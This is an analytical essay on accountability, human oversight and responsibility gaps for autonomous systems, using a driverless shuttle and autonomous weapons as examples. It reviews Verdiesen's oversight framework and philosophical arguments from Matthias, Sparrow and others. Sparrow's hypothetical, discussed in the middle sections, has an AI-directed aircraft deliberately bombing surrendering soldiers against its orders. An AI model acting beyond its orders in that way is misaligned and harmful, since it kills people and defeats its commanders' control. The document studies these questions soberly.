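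The eighty-metre visibility limit is the first type of control. The operations manager would exercise ongoing control by calling the control room on a foggy morning to say that safety matters more than the timetable that day. The regulator's inquiry into the collision is accountability.

### Three layers and three periods

Verdiesen combines Busuioc's three periods with three layers from a model of cyberspace, making nine blocks. The technical layer contains the system itself. Control there has its engineering meaning of a feedback loop that compares the result with the goal and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. The socio-technical layer contains the people who work with the system, and control there means power over what another agent does. The governance layer contains the institutions that supervise those people.

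| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions assign roles and set up forums | (empty) | A forum reviews what happened and can impose sanctions |
| Socio-technical | Operators set limits and learn what the system can and cannot do | Operators understand what the system is doing and supervise it | Operators inspect what the system did and account for it |
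| Technical | The system receives the right input | A feedback mechanism compares results with the goal | People can verify and understand the output |

Before deployment, decisions pass down the table. In the shuttle service, the company bases its operating rules on the regulator's permit, and those rules determine the settings someone enters into the software. After deployment, information passes back up. The company uses the logs to explain the collision, and the regulator reviews that explanation. Ideally, what the regulator learns then influences the next permit.

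The framework's main finding is that one block is empty. Verdiesen found mechanisms in the academic literature by which institutions supervise a system before and after its use, but none by which they supervise it during use. She expects this gap to cause trouble in other blocks, because an institution that doesn't supervise the operators while they work can't later confirm that events happened as the operators say.

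The shuttle service also has an empty block for institutional oversight during deployment, since the regulator grants the permit and investigates accidents but does not watch the route. An inspector in the control room might have noticed that one person was doing too much. But a sealed recorder that the company cannot alter would let the regulator check the company's account of what happened just as well as an inspector could, and probably better if the inspector had been looking at another screen. Live oversight by the regulator is therefore more useful for preventing harm than for establishing the facts afterwards.

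### Three accountability gaps

Many writers have warned that autonomous weapons will create an "accountability gap". Verdiesen points out that they often mean something else by it, such as a harm for which no one is to blame. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, for example, is concerned with war crimes for which no one would be criminally liable. Verdiesen keeps the term for failures in giving an account, and distinguishes three:

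- In a **technical accountability gap**, the design of the machine makes it impossible to retrieve information about its decisions, so its operators cannot give a meaningful account of them.
- In a **socio-technical accountability gap**, an expert could interpret the machine's behaviour, but the operators lack the skill or knowledge. They may also lack the motivation, if they do not expect anyone to ask.
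- In a **governance accountability gap**, the operators might be perfectly able to give an account, but no institution puts pressure on them or their superiors to do so.

Any of the three could occur after the collision in the fog. The software may have kept no record of how it arrived at ninety metres, or it may have kept a detailed record that nobody at the company can read. Or the company's engineers may understand exactly what went wrong, but the country has no regulator for driverless vehicles. The first case requires better logs, the second better training, and the third a new law. Better logs would be useless in the third case, because nobody could make the company hand them over.

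Verdiesen adds that a governance gap also leaves people at the lower levels of an organisation unprotected from its decisions. This is easy to overlook because accountability sounds like a burden. But a formal inquiry would let the shuttle supervisor put on record that the company had decided that one person would watch six feeds. Without an inquiry, people might hear only the company's version.

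A technical gap prevents people from explaining what the machine did, but they can still explain their own actions. If the software keeps no records, the company has to explain why it chose that software, and the manufacturer has to explain why it built the software without record-keeping.

### What the Dutch armed forces already have

Verdiesen compared the nine blocks with the instruments the Dutch armed forces use to control weapons. Before a mission, the UN or NATO issues a mandate that describes the tasks but does not go into detail about weapons. The rules of engagement and the boundaries of the area of operations are more specific, and a "weapon control status" determines how freely troops may fire. During the mission, a forward air controller can apply different levels of control over a weapon's release. Operators can still guide some missiles after launch, but most weapons are "fire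 and forget".

Afterwards, a battle damage assessment establishes what the weapon hit and whether the attack had the intended effect. A report on each use of a weapon also goes through the military police to the public prosecutor. At the end of the mission, the government sends parliament an evaluation and publishes it online. It sometimes orders a second review five years later.

The armed forces also have a targeting process in the block that was empty in the literature. In this cycle, commanders set objectives, develop targets, compare the available means, decide, carry out the attack and assess the result. No independent institution monitors the process. Soldiers who break the law may have to answer to a military court, but only afterwards. Verdiesen also found that the lessons of a review often do not reach the next mandate, perhaps because the Dutch government writes the reviews while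 the UN or NATO writes the mandates.

Verdiesen then asked what would change with a fully autonomous weapon. Two Dutch advisory bodies define this as a weapon that humans decide to deploy, that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria, and that no human can stop after launch. Verdiesen says such a weapon has at most "executive autonomy", meaning it chooses how to reach its goal but not the goal itself. She concludes that two blocks are now deficient. The governance layer still has no independent monitoring during deployment, and the operators no longer have ongoing control because the weapon chooses its own actions.

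This explanation of the operators' lost control is not quite right. In Busuioc's definition, ongoing control covers a system's goals, not its particular actions. A weapon could therefore choose its own actions and remain under ongoing control, as long as someone could change its goal or call it back. The operators lose control because the weapon is defined as one that nobody can stop after launch. The shuttles also choose their own actions, but the supervisor can stop each of them. Operators' control depends on whether they can still reach the system, and designers can often decide that separately from how much the system does by itself.

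Verdiesen also treats the operators' loss of control as a socio-technical accountability gap. But that gap concerned operators who cannot interpret a machine, and the problem here is being unable to stop one. An officer who cannot recall a weapon may still understand very well why it attacked.

### Checking a system from outside

To fill the two deficient blocks, Verdiesen uses the Glass Box approach, which Andrea Aler Tubella and colleagues developed for monitoring AI systems. Before deployment, people turn their values into norms, and the norms into requirements that an outsider can check. For example, the value of lawfulness might lead to a rule against flying near airports, and then to a list of coordinates that the drone must avoid. During deployment, people compare the system's observable behaviour with the requirements. Despite the approach's name, they don't need to see inside the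 system, so manufacturers can keep their software secret. The people checking also need no technical training. Verdiesen adds a review stage, in which a forum examines any violations and the requirements change as a result.

She illustrates the review with an invented attack by an armed drone protecting soldiers who are clearing bombs from a road. The drone is allowed to attack people who aim weapons at the soldiers if facial recognition identifies them, with 99 per cent confidence, as members of an opposing group. It finds three people behind a rock and attacks. A later review shows that the confidence was 100 per cent for two of them and 97 per cent for the third. Auditors find that the drone had used the group's average, 99 per cent, instead of checking each person. The manufacturer corrects the requirement, and a weapons review committee assesses the drone before anyone uses it again.

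The review shows how accountability can improve oversight, since it found a mistake that nobody watching the attack would have seen. But it came too late to help the third person. An operator who sees only a reassuring "99" from the drone has no reason to intervene, so the people who write the requirements have to get them right in advance.

Verdiesen also simulated the planning and evaluation of a flight by an autonomous surveillance drone. The simulation showed that people can set observable limits before a flight and check afterwards whether the drone kept to them. But Verdiesen assumed that nobody could communicate with the drone in the air, so nobody could notice a violation or intervene in time. The simulation therefore does not provide the oversight during deployment that the framework was missing.

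The framework is largely untested. Verdiesen improved it based on discussions with academic, military and industry experts, but she says that the framework, the simulation and the feedback process still need validation with a structured scientific method. For now, the framework is useful as a checklist for finding missing arrangements. Nobody has shown that organisations that fill all nine blocks cause less harm or account for it better.

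### How twelve experts ranked a drone's options

The thesis also includes a small study of how people judge autonomous weapons. Verdiesen invited 33 experts to take part online, of whom 14 accepted and 12 gave usable answers. They came from the Dutch defence ministry, research, policy, industry and a non-governmental organisation. All of them read about a drone protecting soldiers on a road, much like the one in the invented attack, and ranked six options from most to least acceptable:

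| Option | Rank before discussion | Rank after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise weapons and only warn the soldiers | 1 | 1 |
| Recognise weapons and ask permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Also identify the people with 99 per cent confidence, and ask permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| Recognise weapons and attack without asking | 4 | 5 |
| Also identify the people with 99 per cent confidence, and attack without asking | 5 | 4 |
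| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Between the two rankings, the participants chose the values they considered relevant from a list of sixteen and discussed them. They chose accountability, responsibility and meaningful human control, along with safety, proportionality, predictability, reliability and explainability. In one sharp disagreement, a specialist in computer vision thought 99 per cent confidence was not reliable enough, while military participants thought the figure made the system more reliable.

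The order hardly changed after the discussion, and most participants said they had not changed their rankings or had not meant to. Verdiesen suggests that the discussion may have influenced some of them without their noticing. This is possible, but the study had no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion, and with twelve participants, one or two changes of mind could have reversed two neighbouring options. The clearer result is that the experts ranked every option that left the decision to attack with a human above every option that did not.

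An earlier survey of military and civilian staff at the Dutch defence ministry had broadly similar results. The staff were more anxious about autonomous weapons than about drones with human operators, trusted them less, and thought they showed less respect for human dignity. Neither study examined whether people think someone can be responsible without being accountable, or accountable without control. The experts found both accountability and responsibility relevant, but the list presented these as separate items, so the answers do not show how the experts would connect them.

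### Testing the claims on the shuttles

Verdiesen hopes her work will also be useful outside the armed forces, and TU Delft's *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence* mentions transportation as one possibility. A few changes to the shuttle story show how far each of the four claims holds.

Accountability does not require blame. If the permit requires a monthly report, the company has to explain how it staffed the control room in October even if there was no incident, no harm and nobody to blame. This fits the claim that accountability looks backward, because the report is about past conduct.

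It is less clear that accountability is a kind of responsibility. Suppose the regulator wants to please a rival firm and keeps summoning the company over trivial matters. The company is accountable to the regulator, which can question it, judge it and fine it. But this treatment is not fitting, and under van de Poel's formula, backward-looking responsibility depends on what is fitting. Accountability depends on which institutions exist and what powers they have. The claim still holds as a standard for those institutions, because a fair forum demands an account only from those whom it is fitting to hold responsible for their conduct.

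**Blame without a forum.** An engineer at the manufacturer tests the software in fog, sees that it overestimates visibility, and deletes the results to meet a deadline. By the time of the collision, the manufacturer has closed. The engineer lives in a country where neither the shuttle regulator nor the court can question anyone, and belongs to no professional association. The engineer is to blame for hiding the danger but is accountable to no one. Udo Pesch, whom Verdiesen cites, thinks that engineers generally lack a clearly defined forum because they work between the market, the state and science.

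So people do not have to be accountable to be responsible. They do need the ability to explain themselves, which Gardner regards as the basis of the other backward-looking kinds of responsibility. The engineer has that ability. Verdiesen also says that a person with the virtue of responsibility must be willing to give an account. That is plausible, but the engineer is to blame despite lacking that virtue.

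Verdiesen thinks that, in practice, accountability probably also makes people more able and willing to fulfil their duties. An engineer who expected an audit, for example, might have kept the results. But Bovens warns about officials who learn to satisfy their forums without doing better work, which suggests that accountability will not always have this effect.

**Oversight without real power.** This time the supervisor is watching the right feed, sees the cyclist, and presses the stop button three times, but the shuttle does not stop because a wire behind the button is loose. The supervisor had no control over the shuttle but can still tell the regulator what they saw and did, and when. The company may or may not be able to explain why nobody had checked the wiring.

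A person can therefore give an account without having control over the system. For example, an officer who launches a weapon that nobody can recall no longer controls it but can still explain the decision to launch it. Giving an account does require some control over one's own conduct, because a supervisor who was unconscious at the time would have nothing to justify. It also requires information. If all the screens had frozen, a supervisor with a working button could have stopped the shuttle but could not have said much about why it hit the cyclist.

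**Responsibility without oversight.** The company dismisses its supervisor to save money and lets the shuttles run with nobody watching. It still has the same duty to protect cyclists, and it may be more to blame after a collision.

However, the company can hardly fulfil its duty in this way. Verdiesen cites Goodin's point that seeing to something includes checking on it. A company that never checks on its shuttles has not seen to anyone's safety, even if no shuttle ever hits a cyclist. Goodin's argument supports only a limited connection between forward-looking responsibility and oversight. He describes the checking as supervision of oneself, so his argument does not require someone else to watch the company. It also does not require continuous checking. If the shuttles were reliable enough, a monthly check of their visibility estimates might be sufficient.

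An overseer can reduce risk without being accountable. For example, a town might give a retired engineer a switch that stops all six of its autonomous shuttles, and guarantee that nobody will ever question how she uses it. If she stops the shuttles whenever fog settles on the route, her oversight works well and nobody gets hurt. But other people have little more than luck and her good character to rely on. If she let the shuttles run one foggy morning because she wanted a lift to meet a friend, no one could demand her reasons, and the town might not discover the problem until there was an accident.

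The remaining claim is that holding someone to account requires oversight. Verdiesen bases it on writers such as Andreas Schedler and Marina Caparini. In that literature, oversight usually means the supervision of officials and organisations, for example by a parliament, and it can take place entirely after the event. Erika de Wet even treats oversight of international institutions as equivalent to accountability. She includes arrangements in which a parent body can impose sanctions and looser ones that rely mostly on bad publicity. In this sense the claim is true but not very informative, since a forum that questions and judges an organisation is already overseeing it.

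The claim is false if it means that someone must have had the job of overseeing the machine. Even after the company dismissed its supervisor, a court could order the company to explain the dismissal, and could reach a judgment using the shuttle's logs, the injured cyclist's testimony and the company's emails. The court needs evidence and the power to obtain it. An overseer is often a good source of evidence, so a company that wanted to avoid awkward questions might prefer not to have one.

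## Whether autonomous systems leave harms for which no one is responsible

A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for holding someone responsible, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. This can happen without an accountability gap. For example, the shuttle company could give the regulator a complete account of the collision in the fog, which might show that everyone had taken proper care. The cyclist might still feel that someone ought to be to blame for the broken leg.

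### Machines that learn in use

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, and so passes control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks that this arrangement breaks down when machines go on learning after their sale:

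1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So when such a machine causes harm, there is sometimes no one whom it would be just to hold responsible.
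4. Society could avoid this only by giving up learning machines, which is not a realistic option.
5. So society faces a responsibility gap, which traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

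The first premise is plausible for blame but not for every kind of responsibility. Matthias deliberately treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although a law can make a manufacturer pay for harm that it could not have controlled. So the argument shows at most a gap in blame. Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth is controlling a Mars vehicle by radio, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a sandstorm, society bears the cost. He needs a reason why society could not also bear the cost of harm caused by learning machines. His reason seems to be the scale of the problem, since people depend on these machines more and more.

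The second premise conflates predicting which errors a system will make with predicting that it will make some. The lift learns by trial and error, so its manufacturer knows that errors will occur, and roughly of what kind, even though it cannot know which ones. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but many of his critics consider it the main one.

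His own medical example also weakens his argument. A program is used to detect lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. They could not predict which healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis, but they chose which kind of error would be common and can be asked to justify that choice.

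The fourth premise is stronger for cancer diagnosis in remote areas than for lifts. It also leaves out the option of limiting what a machine can learn. If the manufacturer had capped the robot pet's speed, the robot could still have learned to gallop, but perhaps not fast enough to hurt a child.

### A weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated AI, which deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. The weapon has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers, but none that could justify the act. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs as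 follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers can control or predict what it does. At some point it becomes unjust to hold them responsible.
3. At some point it also becomes unjust to hold the commanding officer responsible, because the officer's orders no longer determine what the weapon attacks.
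4. The weapon cannot bear responsibility either, because no one can punish it.
5. So no one can justly bear responsibility for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
6. So it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow supports the first premise in two ways. He says that we treat our enemies "like vermin" if there is no one to take responsibility for killing them, and that we could not prosecute war crimes without being able to identify those responsible. He allows for accidents, so the premise rules out only weapons that typically leave no one responsible. But part of his support points to something less than blame, since he says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. An officer who is not to blame could still answer for the decision to send the weapon, though not for the choice to bomb these soldiers.

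To support the second premise, Sparrow compares the programmers with parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their grown-up children do. The comparison is weak because we excuse the parents on the grounds that their children have become responsible for their own actions, and by Sparrow's own account the weapon has not. He also notes that programmers may have told the military about the weapon's limits, so that those who use it take on the risk. That is a better reason to excuse the programmers, but it makes the officer look more responsible.

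The third premise needs more defence, because armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons but thinks the comparison fails for later ones, because their makers advertise them as better at choosing targets, not as less predictable. An officer who uses such a weapon is relying on choices the officer did not make.

The fourth premise depends on what punishment is. Sparrow argues that docking a machine's wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy or, if it turned out to be innocent, to remorse. He holds that such a machine would be a moral person, and that sending it to war in place of human soldiers would achieve nothing morally. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the fourth premise.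 But Sparrow's conclusion about the machine does not need that premise, since one can also argue that the weapon lacks the capacities of a moral agent and so is not to blame.

Sparrow's most useful comparison is with child soldiers. They make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but they do not understand enough to be responsible for what they do. He expects autonomous weapons to occupy the same position between tools and moral agents. Even so, most people would blame a commander who sent children into battle, partly because of whom the children might kill. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for sending them, not for each killing. His second and third premises therefore depend on whether it is enough that someone is to blame for deploying the weapon, or whether someone must also be to blame for the killing of these particular soldiers.

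A rule that a human must approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time. But Sparrow expects armies to drop such rules, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. The human who approves an attack may also rely on a computer to identify the target. If a pilot fires at an aircraft that the software has wrongly marked as hostile, it is still unclear who is responsible for the marking.

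Sparrow's final position is more careful than the numbered argument. He admits that an army could simply assign responsibility to the commanding officer. It would then risk an injustice to the officer in order to avoid one to the enemy's dead.

### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can disrupt four kinds of responsibility, even when it does not learn during use. Some of their names for the gaps differ from the terms used here. In particular, they use "moral accountability" for what this report calls answerability.

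| Their name for the gap | The sense of responsibility it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability gap | Blame | A car crashes, and everyone involved has a good excuse because no individual could have predicted or prevented it |
| Moral accountability gap | Answerability | A doctor cannot explain to a patient why the software led her to a diagnosis |
| Public accountability gap | Accountability to a public forum | An agency cannot explain a decision about benefits because a private contractor runs the software |
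| Active responsibility gap | Forward-looking responsibility | A manager sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not part of the job |

The gaps also have different causes. A culpability gap can arise because many companies contribute to a single car, as well as because nobody can predict what its software will do. The public gap often has an organisational cause, in that officials who once met the people concerned and decided their cases have lost much of their discretion to programmers and data analysts whose work the public rarely sees. Publishing the source code would not help a citizen whose data had passed through five agencies, one of which had introduced an error.

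An active responsibility gap differs from the others because it can exist without a culpability gap. The manager in the example still has a duty to protect users but fails to recognise it. Military staff also have an active gap if they know their duties but have too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. In such cases there may well be someone to blame, because the manager, for example, ought to have known better. An active gap may even make it easier to find a culprit.

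For the same reason, a remedy for one gap can leave another open. Suppose engineers can explain, after months of work, exactly why the shuttle's software read fifty metres as ninety. Their explanation would help the company answer the cyclist and the regulator. But it would not show that anyone could have foreseen the error in time, so there may still be nobody to blame. Blame does not always require a better explanation either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable for civilian deaths, even if nobody can explain what the weapon did.

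Stricter liability has similar limits. If the shuttle company must pay for every injury, the cyclist gets compensation without proving fault. But a rich company may treat the payments as a cost of business, and the rule does nothing about an engineer who takes a serious risk that happens to hurt no one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to expect a single technical or legal measure to deal with all four gaps. They propose designing for meaningful human control. This is broader than the measures they criticise, but in 2021 they had only outlined how it would address each gap.

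### Whether a gap needs someone to fill it

Daniel Tigard thinks the worry is confused. According to the summary in Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that there is no gap if we can trace responsibility for a machine's action to some human. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, he argues that the demand that somebody be responsible is mistaken, so there is still no gap.

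The second half of this argument moves too quickly, because something may still be missing when nobody is a fitting target for blame. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, blame gives people a reason to take care, helps victims obtain compensation, and gives victims somewhere to direct their resentment. A society in which people regularly had valid excuses would lose some of these benefits. Tigard could answer that this is a reason to want better safety rules and insurance, not evidence that someone ought to be to blame. That answer works for incentives and compensation, which other institutions can provide, but it works less well for resentment, unless victims can learn to think of the harm as bad luck.

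Peter Königs is another sceptic, though other writers describe his position differently. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, list him with Tigard among those who question whether responsibility gaps exist. Kiener cites him for the view that a gap would not be a problem even if it existed. The second view is harder to refute because its opponents have to say exactly what we lose when no one is responsible, and Kiener thinks very few of them have tried.

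Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view that they call deflationism. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions. Deflationists would accept AI on similar terms, provided that it reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and that failures are as rare as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but its meaning for AI is disputed. They also worry about who would decide what technology allows. Engineers may believe that they did everything anyone could expect of them, and an informed outsider may disagree. They note that courts have tended to stop relying on professional opinion alone in medical negligence cases.

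This objection shows that the standard is hard to set, but not that setting one is impossible. If a legislature set a defensible standard for driverless shuttles and the company met it, the deflationist comparison with bridges would be a good one.

### The officer who gave the order

Other writers agree that someone must be responsible for such harms, and argue that someone is. Johannes Himmelreich holds that commanders remain responsible for what they order, even when a machine carries it out. Danaher describes a related proposal by Sven Nyholm. People can be responsible for what others do under their supervision and direction, even when they do not control each action, and Nyholm extends this to machines.

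The proposal fits many cases. An officer who has read test reports about a weapon's mistakes, and sends it where soldiers are likely to surrender, has no excuse when it bombs them. The officer also controlled the most important choice, whether to use the weapon there at all.

Sparrow can make his case harder by changing the details. Suppose the weapon had flown a thousand missions without attacking anyone who was surrendering, and the officer ordered it to destroy a bridge. The officer did not order it to bomb the surrendering soldiers and had no reason to expect that it would. With a human pilot, we would probably excuse the officer and blame the pilot. If the weapon cannot be to blame, we must either excuse everyone or hold the officer to a stricter standard than officers who command people.

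A stricter standard has some merit. An officer who chooses a machine over a human pilot knows that there will be no pilot to blame if things go wrong, and can reasonably be expected to take more care. But this demand is still limited, and an officer who meets it has a good excuse, so Himmelreich's reply narrows the responsibility gap without closing it. Whether the law holds commanders responsible for what their machines do is a separate question from whether they deserve blame.

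### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues that AI leaves an abundance of responsible people rather than a shortage. His theory of strict answerability requires a duty and a causal contribution to the harm, but not fault. Driverless vehicles involve software engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers, safety consultants and users, most of whom have a duty to guard against crashes.

Kiener applies his theory to different causal arrangements. Suppose an engineer's software and an owner's settings both make a car speed up, and either alone would have caused the crash. Both people are fully answerable, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. But suppose the owner's settings caused the crash, and the engineer's faulty backup system would have caused it if they had not. The engineer then contributed nothing to the crash and does not have to answer for it. This follows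 from his theory, but it makes answerability partly a matter of luck, since the backup is just as faulty whether or not it causes a crash.

An abundance of responsible people creates its own dilemma, because there are too many for anyone to hold all of them answerable, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. Kiener may exaggerate the difficulty of holding them all answerable, since a public inquiry can question dozens of witnesses, but it is a real problem for a cyclist with a broken leg who only wants to know whom to write to.

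Kiener's solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. In an earlier article, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, he asks whether certain people could take responsibility for harm from AI simply by saying so. An obvious objection is that words cannot create responsibility from nothing. Kiener can now reply that the volunteer was answerable all along, and that by coming forward they give others permission to single them out. This would work well if the head of the shuttle company volunteered, but less well if the company pressured a junior engineer into it.

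The main objection to Kiener is that he has filled a different gap from the one Matthias and Sparrow described. They said that there might be no one to blame, and that would still be true if many blameless people gave explanations. Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. He thinks that if people reliably answered for the harm they helped to cause, there would be no further need for blame, except where their answers revealed a fault. He challenges his opponents to say what that further need would be.

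This is a good reply for an accident in fog, because a full explanation, an apology and compensation may be all that the cyclist could reasonably want from people who took proper care. It is less convincing for the surrendering soldiers. Programmers would tell their families about tests and an officer would tell them about orders, but nobody could say that they had decided to kill the soldiers and explain why.

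### Replacing responsibility gaps with control gaps

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist and think the search for them has distracted from a practical danger. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting and no human can be blamed for it. They count organisations as artificial agents because a committee can reach a decision that none of its members directly supports.

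They offer two explanations of why people see gaps where there are none. Sometimes the harm was just an accident, and no one is to blame. In other cases, someone is indirectly to blame because of an earlier decision, as a drunk driver is. A manufacturer that could not stop its software from misreading the fog may have been able to test it in fog the year before.

Together, these explanations cover most real accidents, but whether there is a gap also depends partly on how a gap is defined. If blame is fitting only for what a moral agent does, and a shuttle is not a moral agent, then blame is never fitting for what a shuttle does, and the first condition automatically fails. On the looser definition of a gap as a harm that seems to call for holding someone responsible, gaps may still exist.

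In Sparrow's example of a weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers, whether there is a responsibility gap depends on whether the bombing is a crime. On Gardner's view of wrongdoing, a weapon that cannot be guided by norms has not committed a crime, and the soldiers' deaths are a disaster, like deaths in an avalanche. If the bombing is a crime, there must be a criminal, and the lack of one leaves a gap. Sparrow makes it tempting to call the bombing a crime by giving the weapon motives such as revenge. But the more we believe in those motives, the less obvious it is that the weapon could not be to blame.

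Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose worrying about control gaps instead. A control gap exists when the moral control that an agent ought to have, or at least to imitate, exceeds the causal control it exercises. A shuttle on a public road affects people's safety as a human driver does, but it does not respond to moral considerations as a careful driver would. Such gaps expose people to risk, so there is a duty to close them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention four methods: giving the agent moral agency, meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control. An earlier article, *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023), argued that autonomous machines should meet a morally acceptable level of risk.

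This is good advice for designers, who can act on it before anyone gets hurt, but it does not settle what to say after an accident. An acceptable level of risk is rarely zero, so machines that meet the standard will still harm a few people, some of whom will ask who is responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, like the deflationists, would tell them that nobody is to blame.

Others have since questioned the concept itself. Veluwenkamp returned to it in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), which calls the current concept defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the problem reduces to one of two older ones. Depending on how we understand the agency of AI, it is either a case of the problem of many hands or a reason to accept that groups can be responsible as groups.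 If that is right, the gap is as difficult to resolve as those older problems.

### Gaps that people might want

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged fifty and eighty, may have good reasons for her choice and still feel that she has failed the patient who dies.

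Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which he calls illusionism. They can delegate it to someone else, who then bears the burden. Or they can make the choice and live with the consequences, which he calls responsibilisation. Each has drawbacks. Delegating to an autonomous machine could reduce the human burden, because a machine does not suffer over the choice afterwards. To gain this benefit, people would have to accept that no one is fully responsible for the machine's choice.

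He claims only that this is sometimes true, and he admits that some designs make the burden heavier. The ventilator case faces a serious difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether the software should favour younger patients, patients with better chances or whoever arrived first. The tragic choice then moves from the doctor to the hospital or the software company, which makes it once for thousands of patients. That may spare the doctor, but someone has still made the choice, and the dead patient's family could still ask them for their reasons.

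Danaher's argument also covers fewer cases than his paper's title might suggest. The collision in the fog did not involve a tragic choice in his sense, because the shuttle could have pulled over without wronging anyone. Bombing people who are surrendering is not a tragic choice either. The argument therefore gives no reason to welcome the gaps that worried Matthias and Sparrow.

### Blame for a robot pilot in three countries

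In 2016, Danaher had been more worried about gaps. He argued that people are retributivists, meaning that when an agent causes harm, they want to find somebody who deserves punishment for it. If autonomous systems cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment, that desire has no proper target, which he called a retribution gap. Kneer and Christen list the dangers he saw in it: people might blame the wrong person, companies might steer blame towards their machines, and repeated disappointment might weaken trust in the law. Danaher, who had some sympathy for retributivism, also thought that its opponents might use the gap to argue against it.

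Kneer and Christen tested part of this with an online experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany. They recruited 398 people and kept 307, after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered the first main question in under fifteen seconds or were not native speakers of the survey's language. Participants read a story based on Sparrow's, in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. For roughly half the participants, the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for the rest it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

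Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less morally responsible than the human pilot, and the general more responsible for sending the robot than for sending Woods. The differences in the table are in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
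| How much less responsible the robot was than the human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more responsible the general was for sending the robot | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| The robot's average rating | Above the midpoint | Not clearly different from the midpoint | Above the midpoint |

When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions. Participants seem to have assigned the general some of the responsibility that they did not assign to the robot, though they still held the general less responsible than a human pilot. In one passage of the discussion, Kneer and Christen describe participants as partly excusing commanders who work with an autonomous system, but the ratings of the general suggest the opposite.

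Kneer and Christen did not ask participants whether anyone should be punished. They interpret the ratings as evidence of strong retributive inclinations, but a person can consider a general morally responsible and want an apology, a resignation or just an explanation. The ratings therefore support Danaher's claim that people keep looking for someone responsible, but do not show whether they want retribution. Participants could also rate only the pilot and the general, so they could not assign responsibility to the manufacturer. The averages did not differ significantly, but this does not prove that the two totals were equal. Kneer and Christen acknowledge that they used a single story and that all three countries are rich, industrialised democracies.

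The results do correct some claims about psychology. Sparrow wrote that people typically "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants did not. They may have believed that EMEX2 had intentions, which the story almost leads readers to think, or they may have called it responsible without believing that it was. Kneer and Christen's experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Either way, a manufacturer that wanted to shift blame to its product might find the public fairly receptive.

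Ratings like these cannot show whether a responsibility gap exists. If most people hold the general responsible, a sceptic such as Himmelreich can say that they are right, while Sparrow can say that they are making the mistake he feared and blaming an officer unfairly. To decide between them, we would need to know whether the general could have foreseen the bombing, and the story does not include that information. The ratings do show that people still think someone should be responsible for the harm, which is one half of the definition of a gap.

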